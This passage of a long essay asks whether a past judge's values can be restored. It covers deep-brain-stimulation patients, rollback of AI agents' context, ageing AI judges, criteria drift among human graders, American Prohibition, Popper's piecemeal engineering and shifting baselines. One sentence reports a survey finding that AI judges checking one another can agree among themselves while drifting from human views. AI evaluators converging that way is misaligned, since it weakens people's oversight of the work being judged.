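The man they consulted had lived through three more years of illness, so he wasn't exactly the judge from before the implant. But unlike the town's original residents, he knew a good deal about both conditions, and he decided not to remain the judge. Restoring an earlier judge for one decision is therefore different from restoring it for good, which that judge may not want even where it is possible.

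Only one of the two judges was competent, so the doctors didn't have to weigh them against each other. His choice resembles an advance directive, except that his doctors could turn the current down a year later and ask whether he still agreed. He would be bedridden during each consultation, but he could reconsider a decision that would otherwise become final.

Doctors can also use the same switch to return the decision to a manic patient who refuses to let them adjust his device. Schermer reports that some patients refuse because they don't realise that anything is wrong. She thinks doctors may intervene if an incompetent patient is seriously harming himself or others, and that he can decide for himself once his competence returns. She adds that dilemmas as stark as the one in the 2004 case seem to be rare.

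### Ruth's two answers

Switching the device off gives less guidance if the patient is competent either way. Meier and D'Sa say stimulation has a *threshold effect* when it moves a patient above or below the legal standard for making a decision. In England and Wales, she must be able to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate her choice. Stimulation has a *supra-threshold effect* when she meets the standard with the device on or off but chooses differently.

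A person may make decisions better with stimulation than without it. Meier and D'Sa imagine Margaret, who has epilepsy. She has seizures when her device is off and can make complicated decisions only when it is on.

Their other invented patient, Ruth, has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and learns that she has bowel cancer. Surgeons could give her a stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. This would improve her quality of life but leave the cancer in place. They could instead try to remove the cancer in a more difficult operation with a longer recovery. Ruth passes the legal test whether the device is on or off. With it on, she is in low spirits and finds the risks of the larger operation unacceptable. With it off, she is more cheerful and more confident that she could manage.

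Ruth's values may be the same in both states, with her mood affecting only how likely or how bearable the risks seem to her. If so, this isn't a case of value drift, but her surgeons still have two competent answers and can act on only one.

Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors offer such patients a second consultation with the device in the other state. They suggest five strategies for cases where the answers differ.

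One option is to follow the choice Ruth makes in her usual state. If her device is normally on, she gets the stoma. She would probably keep accepting that choice, since she would live with the result in the same state in which she made it. But if her doctors later have to reduce the current, she may regret turning down the larger operation.

**Following the latest decision** gives Ruth the most time to think and learn about her options, and clinics often work this way already. But doctors may have to change her settings while they investigate the cancer, so her last answer could come from a state in which she has spent very little time.

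Following Ruth's earliest decision would mean relying on the one she had the least time to consider in light of new information, and the state of her device at that first consultation may be a matter of chance. This strategy would also require changing the law, which lets competent patients revise their decisions.

Ruth saw her surgeons first with the device on and then with it off. Following her latest decision would therefore mean the larger operation, and following her earliest would mean the stoma. If the appointments had been in the reverse order and she had given the same answer in each state, each rule would have given the opposite result.

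One approach is to have Ruth respond in one state to the reasons she gave in the other. Doctors record her choice and reasons word for word, switch the device and wait until the effect has changed. They ask her to choose and explain herself again before they show her what she said the first time and ask whether it changes her mind. Meier and D'Sa expect this to give the most detailed picture of what she wants, but it takes a lot of the doctors' time. Her final answer also comes from the state in which she reads the record. Her doctors could switch the device back and let her reconsider in the first state, but she might still give two different answers.

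Surgeons can redesign the treatment options until Ruth chooses the same one in both states. The town's option of sending a familiar carer whenever one could arrive on time was a redesign of this kind. Medicine often allows less flexibility, and if surgeons keep removing whatever her two states disagree about, they could end up offering her only one real plan, and her agreement to it would mean little.

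### Memory and the missing neutral viewpoint

Memory is one of two limits on any attempt to bring Ruth's earlier judge back. When the device is switched off, Ruth still remembers the first consultation, what she chose and why. Meier and D'Sa conclude that switching can never fully return someone to a previous condition, because whatever they experienced in between will probably influence their second answer.

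Varying the order across a group of patients, as with the volunteers who try both rotas, would show how much the order matters on average. But Ruth can have her first consultation only once, so her surgeons can't know what she would have said with the device off if nobody had asked her before.

The other limit is that Ruth has no neutral state from which to compare her two answers, since the device is always either on or off. She can't simply work out its influence and discount it either. Meier and D'Sa note that patients often can't separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, because both fit into one story that makes sense to them.

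Meier and D'Sa allow that a patient's authentic preferences may sometimes be the ones she expresses with stimulation rather than without it, because Ruth's illness still affects her when the device is off, and a person may come to regard an implant she has had for years as part of who she is. Meier and D'Sa don't rank their five strategies, because a ranking would require a theory of authenticity, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right.

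A doctor could ask which answer better fits the story of Ruth's life, but few doctors know their patients well enough. A relative might know her well enough, but would bring their own hopes for her treatment, and Ruth would have to agree to involve them. She could also refuse altogether, because doctors may recommend that a competent patient change her settings for a consultation but can't insist on it.

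### What developers can restore

Memory is much less of an obstacle with AI agents. Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's situation into two parts. Its *epistemic state* is its context, the text and other information it is working from. Its *world state* is the set of changes it has made outside itself. A program can always restore an earlier epistemic state by deleting everything added to the context since then, but it can restore the world state only as far as the agent's actions can be undone.

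Suppose an agent is organising a conference. At step 8 it emails the date to forty guests, and at step 12 the user picks a different date. Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and cuts the context back to just before it, here to step 7. It then compensates for the later actions where it can, for example by sending a correction, and lets the agent plan again from there. The guests still have the original email, but the agent's context no longer contains it. The method therefore has to give the agent a description of the current situation, or the agent might plan as if it had never emailed the guests.

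In 1,008 test runs with simulated tools, this produced results about as good as restarting the whole task, while wasting 14.6 times fewer completed steps. Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". For example, improving an agent's planner would not let it unsend an email.

A developer is in the opposite position to the town, because they can restore an agent's earlier context but perhaps not the world it was working in.

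Context is only part of an AI judge. Further training changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to any given text, so developers who have done this also need a saved copy of the old ones. With the old weights, context and settings, they can question the earlier judge as if no time had passed. They can also run the earlier and later versions side by side, with no memory of each other's answers. Ruth's doctors can't do either of these things. But if the two versions disagree, the developers still have no neutral viewpoint, because a third model would bring its own standards.

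### An old judge of new work

Developers often use one AI model to judge the answers of others, so it matters whether such a judge stays accurate over time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to the same question. They trained some on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones. On difficult mathematics problems, the weaker models got 17–26% of answers right and the stronger ones 42–50%.

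Every judge trained on the older answers was less accurate on the newer ones. Judges trained on the newer answers usually did better on those than on the older ones, so the newer answers weren't simply harder to judge. Retraining on newer answers improved accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points, with little or no loss on the older ones.

A saved judge can thus keep the same standard while getting worse at applying it. These questions had correct answers, so values were not in dispute, yet the old judges made more mistakes when the work changed. The judges were small models by current standards, and larger ones might stay accurate for longer. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about asking the town's first-year judge to assess a service that nobody could have imagined that year.

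Developers can also preserve human judgments by fitting an AI evaluator to people's ratings. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested this with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each rated six research ideas from an AI system and one written by humans. Zhang and colleagues fitted an AI evaluator to these ratings and used it to choose six AI ideas for a second round, typically about three weeks later. The human-written idea appeared again unchanged, and nobody had told the participants it would.

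The scientists scored the second set of AI ideas 0.29 points higher than the first on a scale from 0 to 10, but their scores for the unchanged idea also rose, by 0.44 points. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted each scientist's own change on that idea, the AI ideas scored about 0.16 points lower than before. The scientists had become slightly more generous, and the evaluator had apparently found no better ideas.

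This is weaker evidence of drift than the paper's title suggests. The rise of 0.44 was not statistically significant, and each scientist rated only one idea twice. The study gives better evidence that individual ratings are unreliable. A scientist's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed. The importance scientists gave to criteria such as originality and clarity didn't change detectably, so even a real shift might have been in how strictly they marked rather than in what they valued.

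The council could have used the repeated idea by asking residents to rate the same written description of the old rota every year. Because the description would have stayed the same, changes in the ratings would have shown how the residents' judgment was changing.

### Criteria that change during grading

Instead of saving a judge, people can write down its criteria and apply them later. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found a difficulty with this when people graded the output of AI models. Participants needed criteria to grade, but they also had to grade some outputs before they could say what their criteria were. The paper calls the resulting changes in criteria *criteria drift*.

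Participants' criteria drifted in two ways. They added criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model was producing. Some also resisted drift unhelpfully, by giving an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with their earlier grades, so their grades reflected a standard they no longer held.

If people discover their criteria by grading, a list written beforehand isn't a full record of the original judge's criteria. The first-year residents may never have written down that a carer should know where the spare key is, because every carer they'd had knew it. They would have added it the first morning a stranger came who didn't know. The later criterion counts as a change from the original list, but the residents might say they had always cared about it.

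But seeing outputs can also mislead people about what matters. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), participants set criteria before and after seeing a model's output, and were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability afterwards. The paper raises the question of how much of this was genuine drift and how much was just a reaction to those particular outputs. It treats the change as more worrying in experts, who had based their first criteria on their knowledge of the subject, than in ordinary users, who may need to see some output to find out what they want.

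Even a list that nobody edits doesn't keep judgments fixed. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated a chatbot's answers over three rounds. They merged the separate written criteria into a few general impressions, and they tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They still disagreed after the task became simpler, and when they gave the same score, they gave different reasons. A council in the first year and another in the tenth could therefore apply the same list using different standards.

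### Putting questions to a saved judge

Suppose the council had trained an AI model on detailed interviews with its first-year residents and stored it. The model would only be a stand-in for them, but assume for now that it's a good one.

In the tenth year, the council could ask the saved judge whether a rota run by new coordinators with unfamiliar carers would count as the service the council had promised to bring back. A saved judge helps most here because the question is what the original residents meant. The council could also use the saved answers to correct residents who now believe they never much minded who came.

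Asking the model to rank the two rotas would help less, because the council could have recorded that ranking in the first year and would still have to decide how much weight to give it. The council would also have to choose which year's judge to save, and that choice would partly determine the answer.

A saved judge can be tested in a way that a living resident can't, because each trial can use a fresh copy, while a resident can't unhear an argument. The council could give one copy of the model ten years of records on missed medicines and kept appointments, give another the company's advertising, and see whether either copy's ranking changes. If the plain records change the first copy's ranking, the original residents would probably have accepted the reasons for the change, which is close to Shemmer's requirement of justifiability. If only the advertising changes the ranking, the council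 has grounds for suspicion.

The copy has never lived with punctual visits, so if it still gives the earlier verdict, that doesn't prove the residents were wrong to change their minds. The test also depends on a model whose answers may be unstable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluation fails, reports that the verdicts of AI judges vary with the wording of the question, the criteria and the language. It adds that AI judges checking one another in a chain can come to agree while moving away from what people think. The council would need to repeat its questions in different words and compare the model's answers with first-year interviews that were kept out of its training.

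## Reversing laws, practices and norms

Nobody can store a whole society and question it again later. When a country lifts a ban after many years, the people who lift it have lived under it, and some of them can't remember anything else. The old rule may come back (a *legal return*), as may the old behaviour (a *behavioural return*) and the old belief that there was nothing wrong with it (a *normative return*). A formal model that uses a single label for the town's earlier state, such as "human-run rota", doesn't distinguish between these. Adding the judge's values to the state separates out the normative return but still treats what the law allows and what people do as one fact.

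A law, a practice or a norm can return without the other two. Suppose a country bans Sunday shopping and reconsiders after thirty years. If parliament repeals the ban but customers, now used to long family lunches, stay at home and still think nobody should have to work on a Sunday, only the old law has returned. If the ban stays but shopkeepers start serving people at the back door, and the customers feel guilty and would vote to keep the ban, only the old practice has returned. If nearly everyone comes to think Sunday shopping is harmless again but shopkeepers still obey the ban, only the old norm has returned.

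### American Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1919, banned making, transporting and selling intoxicating drinks throughout the United States from January 1920. The Twenty-First Amendment repealed it in December 1933. According to the historian Jack Blocker's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006), repeal did not fully restore the earlier legal position. Some states kept their own bans, the last of them until 1966, and most others moved licensing from towns to state boards. The country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later, and most of them never reopened after repeal.

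Drinking took longer to recover than the law took to change back. The table compares figures for pure alcohol from Ohio State University's *U.S. Consumption of Beverage Alcohol* with levels in two periods before the ban.

| Years | Gallons per person of drinking age | Share of 1911–15 level | Share of 1916–19 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911–15 | 2.56 | 100% | 131% |
| 1916–19 | 1.96 | 77% | 100% |
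| 1934 | 0.97 | 38% | 49% |
| 1942 | 1.97 | 77% | 101% |
| 1960 | 2.07 | 81% | 106% |
| 1971 | 2.59 | 101% | 132% |

Nobody recorded alcohol consumption while the trade was illegal. Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated it from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level and then rose within several years to 60–70%, so much of the recovery came before repeal. They put the return to roughly the old level in the decade after repeal, while Blocker puts it in the early 1970s. The gap of some thirty years may come from the choice of baseline. By 1916–19, many states had their own bans and the federal government had halted distilling to save grain for the war, so a baseline from those years would be lower and regained sooner.

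In 1972, average alcohol consumption was 2.56 gallons, exactly as in 1911–15, but the mix of drinks had changed. Beer had fallen from 1.48 gallons before the ban to 1.17, while spirits had risen from 0.94 to 1.09 and wine from 0.14 to 0.30. The saloons where men used to drink had gone, and by the end of the century Americans drank two thirds of their alcohol at home or at private parties. A health official who measures total consumption would call this a return to drinking as it was before the ban, though a saloon-keeper would not.

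An average also doesn't show how many people drink. Blocker reports that 42% of Americans told pollsters in 1939 that they never drank, and 38% in 1960. Average consumption in those years was 1.51 and 2.07 gallons, or about 2.6 and 3.3 gallons per drinker. Most of the rise therefore came from drinkers drinking more rather than from abstainers taking up drinking.

None of these figures measures whether norms about drinking returned to what they were before the ban, when much of the country disapproved of alcohol. According to *From Prohibition to Regulation* (Levine and Reinarman, 1991), temperance supporters saw alcohol roughly as people now see heroin, believing that it led even moderate users into addiction. Novels and films before 1920 seldom showed drinking favourably, and many newspapers refused to advertise alcohol. Americans drank as much in 1971 as in 1913, but in 1913 they were six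 years from banning alcohol. If the norm had returned along with the level of drinking, a new campaign for a ban should have followed.

Votes don't measure the norm either. Many supporters of Prohibition, known as "drinking drys", drank at home but wanted to close the saloons other people used. In the late 1930s, years after repeal, two fifths of Americans still favoured a national ban. Repeal had owed more to the Depression than to any change in opinion about drink, since the arguments that moved voters in 1932 and 1933 were about taxes and jobs. A voter who thought beer immoral could still vote for repeal because her brother needed work at a brewery.

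Abstaining is just as ambiguous. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans who don't drink why they don't, 24% said they had no desire to, 16% that they didn't like it and 14% that it was unhealthy. A survey that only counted abstainers, without asking their reasons, would group these people with those who think drinking is wrong.

### Removing a cause without removing its effect

Many social changes are not undone when their cause is reversed. The sociologist Stanley Lieberson (1985), in *Making It Count*, distinguishes symmetric from asymmetric causation. Suppose changing X from x₁ to x₂ changes Y from y₁ to y₂. The causation is symmetric if changing X back to x₁ brings Y back to y₁, and asymmetric if Y stays at y₂ or moves somewhere else. One of his examples is the spread of English, which British and American power helped to make the main language of international communication. If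 that power declined, people would probably go on using English because so many others had already learned it.

Asymmetric causation doesn't make an effect permanent. Setting a fallen bookcase upright won't mend a person's leg that it broke, but the bone can heal by another process. Attitudes are a common reason why social effects outlast their causes. If wages fall in a region, fewer people may marry because they can't afford a household. After some years, they may come to see living unmarried as normal and may stay unmarried when wages recover.

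A researcher who assumes symmetry can miss such an effect altogether. Suppose wages fall from 100 to 80, return to 100, fall to 80 again and return to 100. The marriage rate starts at 70, drops to 50 when wages first fall and stays there. The average rate is then 57 in high-wage periods and 50 in low-wage periods. The difference of 7 understates the first fall's effect of 20, and it shrinks towards zero as the swings continue.

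Prohibition may be a case of this kind. Miron and Zwiebel found that consumption was almost the same just after repeal as in the ban's last years. Blocker's explanation is that part of a generation had grown up under the ban drinking little or nothing, and kept these habits when alcohol became legal. But the ban may also have been having little effect by then, so that repeal changed little. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999), a later paper, Miron concluded that the ban had reduced drinking only modestly and might even have increased it. He suggests that people may have wanted alcohol more because it was forbidden, which would mean that the ban changed preferences in the opposite direction from what its supporters intended. He finds more support in the data for another possibility, that the black market kept prices from rising much.

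The Depression makes these explanations hard to separate, because people with little money drink less whatever the law allows. Blocker therefore relies on the prosperous 1950s, when consumption was still only about 2 gallons. That is well below the level of 1911–15 but slightly above that of 1916–19, so it is evidence of a lasting effect only if the earlier period is the right baseline. The earlier period is probably the better choice, because bans and war had already reduced drinking in the later one. But measuring the ban's effect also requires knowing how much people would have drunk without it, which can't be observed.

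Drinking later recovered partly because the liquor industry ran advertisements showing hostesses serving drinks at home, and because refrigerators and aluminium cans made it easy to keep beer there. Lifting the ban allowed drinking to return to its old level, but it did so only after people formed new habits. In the town, cancelling the AI contract would remove whatever taught residents to value punctuality, but they might go on valuing it for much the same reason that people go on speaking English.

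### Long plans and small steps

Campaigners for Prohibition expected it to take a long time to work. According to Blocker, they hoped that drinkers with settled habits would die off while a new generation grew up sober. Their plan thus relied on a new generation to judge the ban. But many young people, especially college students, came to see it as part of a stifling old order.

Karl Popper thought that any sweeping, long-term plan for society could fail because people's aims may change before it is complete. He made this argument in a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and reality in society*, and again in the ninth chapter of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His target is the "Utopian engineer", who draws up a blueprint for a whole society and then tries to build it. The blueprint is useful only if it remains the basis of the work until the end, but rebuilding a society takes many years and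 unsettles what people believe as well as how they live. The people who inherit the project may no longer want the society in the blueprint, and the steps already taken may even lead away from what they do want. If they draw up their own blueprint, the same thing can happen to them, so people could make sacrifices for generations without completing any of the plans.

Popper says that only belief in a single, unchanging ideal, together with rational ways of finding out what it is and how to reach it, could rescue the method. A planner might instead try to change people until they like the result. Popper argues in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944) that moulding people to fit the new society removes any test of whether it has succeeded, because any complaint can be dismissed as a sign that the person hasn't been moulded enough.

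Popper instead recommends "piecemeal" engineering, which reforms one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts, and targets the worst existing evils rather than the greatest good. Mistakes then do less damage and are easier to correct. People can also agree on evils more readily than on ideals, because those who suffer can judge their own suffering, and others can hardly claim they would want to trade places with them.

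This method still needs a judge whose standards stay the same for some time. In a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib, Popper describes the reformer "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved". The comparison works only if the reformer judges the results by the same standard that shaped the expectations. Suppose the town had introduced its AI system one street at a time, hoping for punctual visits and fearing that residents would lose carers they knew. If residents had stopped caring about that loss by the first review, the reviewers would have recorded a success with no drawbacks.

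However, the standard has to last only until the next review, not until a blueprint is completed. Popper's focus on suffering also helps, because opinions about hunger and pain probably change less than opinions about the ideal society. It helps less with losses that people get used to, like that of the residents who spent years asking for the same carer and then stopped. Small steps can also turn into what Ullmann-Margalit calls drifting. Econlib raises a related doubt: American health care grew out of such piecemeal reforms, and most people agree that it has serious flaws.

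It isn't always clear whether a reform is what Popper called piecemeal or utopian engineering. Prohibition's supporters were fighting an evil, as Popper advises. Cirrhosis of the liver killed about 15 people in every 100,000 a year in the early twentieth century. They also tried persuasion, mutual aid and local bans before a national one. Popper could answer that closing a whole industry across a continent was not a small step. But someone who had approved each local ban might have seen the amendment as the next step.

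### Irreversible for whom

A government may also be able to correct its mistake easily when the people affected cannot. This is why Pols and Romijn define irreversibility relative to a party. They argue that without a party the word applies to everything, because time never runs backwards, or to nothing, because unlimited time and resources could undo almost any effect. Naming a party makes it possible to say how much time and effort is too much.

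Pols and Romijn call a change *universally* irreversible if humanity as a whole could not reverse it, as when the last speaker of a language dies, and *locally* irreversible if only some group could not. For example, a nation's gay minority cannot repeal an anti-gay law by itself. A later government might repeal it, but they say that policymakers should treat any such law as permanent unless it has an expiry date. A government's claim that "we can always repeal it" therefore offers the minority little reassurance, since the minority cannot make the government do so.

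Pols and Romijn test their definition on foreign companies that leased land in Tanzania to grow crops for fuel. In Kisarawe district, the British firm Sun Biofuels took a 99-year lease on land that villagers had farmed, and planted close to 2,000 hectares with jatropha, a shrub with oily seeds. The company destroyed a swamp that had supplied the villagers with water in the dry months. Bergius (2012) surveyed the villagers and found that getting water had previously taken them 15 to 30 minutes, but they now had to walk up to ten kilometres for it. The company went bankrupt after five years. Its lease passed to another investor, who planned a cattle ranch, rather than returning to the villages, and the villagers had no machinery to dig the swamp out again. The plantation was temporary for the company, but its effects on the villagers continued after the company left. This is asymmetric causation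 without any change in values.

The definition is harder to apply when the party is a community. The test is whether the effects will last for the party's lifetime, and a village can outlive everyone in it. When a 99-year lease ends, the village may still be there to take the land back, but its residents will never have farmed it. They may have no reason to consider the swamp irreplaceable, because they will know it only from stories about their great-grandparents.

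### When the starting point moves

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly (1995) described this kind of forgetting in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of scientists takes the size and variety of fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts from a smaller stock and takes that as normal. If stocks fall by 20% during each of five generations, each generation reports a 20% loss, but about two thirds of the original stock has gone.

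In these cases the judge's baseline changes, though the judge's values may stay the same. Pauly's scientists could all care equally about fish and still set different targets for recovery. A scientist who restored the stock to its 1980 level might sincerely call the decline reversed, while a scientist from 1930 would not.

Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) looked for the effect in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*, a survey of 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. Part of this gap is to be expected, because older people have had more years to see declines. Stronger evidence for the effect is that few of the young fishers realised large fish had ever been common, although people who had caught them were still alive.

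*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore et al., 2019) comes closer to separating baselines from values. It analysed more than two billion social media posts from the United States. People commented on unusual temperatures at first, but stopped mentioning them after a few years of similar weather. Their posts still showed the same drop in mood when the weather was extreme. They had come to treat such weather as normal but still disliked it. Posts are only a rough guide to how people feel, but the result suggests that silence about a loss is poor evidence that people no longer mind it.

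In the council's ten-year review, a resident who first needed care in the sixth year may not ask for a familiar carer, because she doesn't know that anyone ever had one. Old records could show her that people once did, and she might then want the same. If she reads them and still prefers punctual carers she doesn't know, her answer reflects her values.

### A judge made of many people

The majority view in a town can change without any resident changing her mind, because people who die or move away may be replaced by people with different preferences. Suppose that 100 residents receive care and 70 of them prefer familiar carers. Each year, a random tenth leave and the same number arrive, and only 30% of the newcomers prefer familiar carers. After ten years, about 35 of the original residents remain, of whom 24 or 25 prefer familiar carers, as do about 20 of the 65 newcomers. The share has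 fallen from 70% to 44%, so a vote to restore the old rota now fails. Arguments about people outgrowing their earlier values don't apply here, because no resident's preference has changed.

Similarly, "the American people" adopted Prohibition in 1919 and repealed it in 1933, but the people who had a say were different, and so was the procedure. Women gained the vote nationwide in 1920, and hundreds of thousands of them later joined an organisation that campaigned for repeal. State legislatures had ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, while specially elected conventions ratified its repeal.

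The original judge may not have had one settled view. Congress wrote the Volstead Act, which defined an intoxicating drink as one with at least 0.5% alcohol, only after the states had ratified the Eighteenth Amendment. Brewers had expected ordinary beer to stay legal, and some voters had meant to restrain other people's drinking and were shocked that the law applied to their own. Anyone judging repeal by the values of 1919 would have to decide whether to use the values of people who wanted no alcohol at all or of people who wanted fewer saloons.

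Disagreement can even leave a group without any collective ranking. Suppose the town is choosing between the old rota, the AI-run rota, and a mixed one in which the software sends familiar carers when it can. A third of residents rank them old, mixed, AI-run. Another third rank them mixed, AI-run, old. The rest, who think the mixed rota would give them the worst of both, rank them AI-run, old, mixed. Two thirds then prefer the old rota to the mixed one, two thirds prefer the mixed one to the AI-run rota, and two thirds prefer the AI-run rota to the old one. If the council first holds a vote between old and mixed and then puts the winner against AI-run, the AI-run rota wins. If it starts with old against AI-run and then puts the winner against mixed, the mixed rota wins. Two councils could get different results from the same residents, and an observer comparing the results might wrongly report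 that the residents' values had changed.

To find out whether residents' values had changed, the council would have to follow individuals, ask them to rank every option, and record departures and arrivals separately. Comparing a vote in the first year with one in the tenth would mix together the effects of persuasion, experience, deaths, new arrivals and ballot order.
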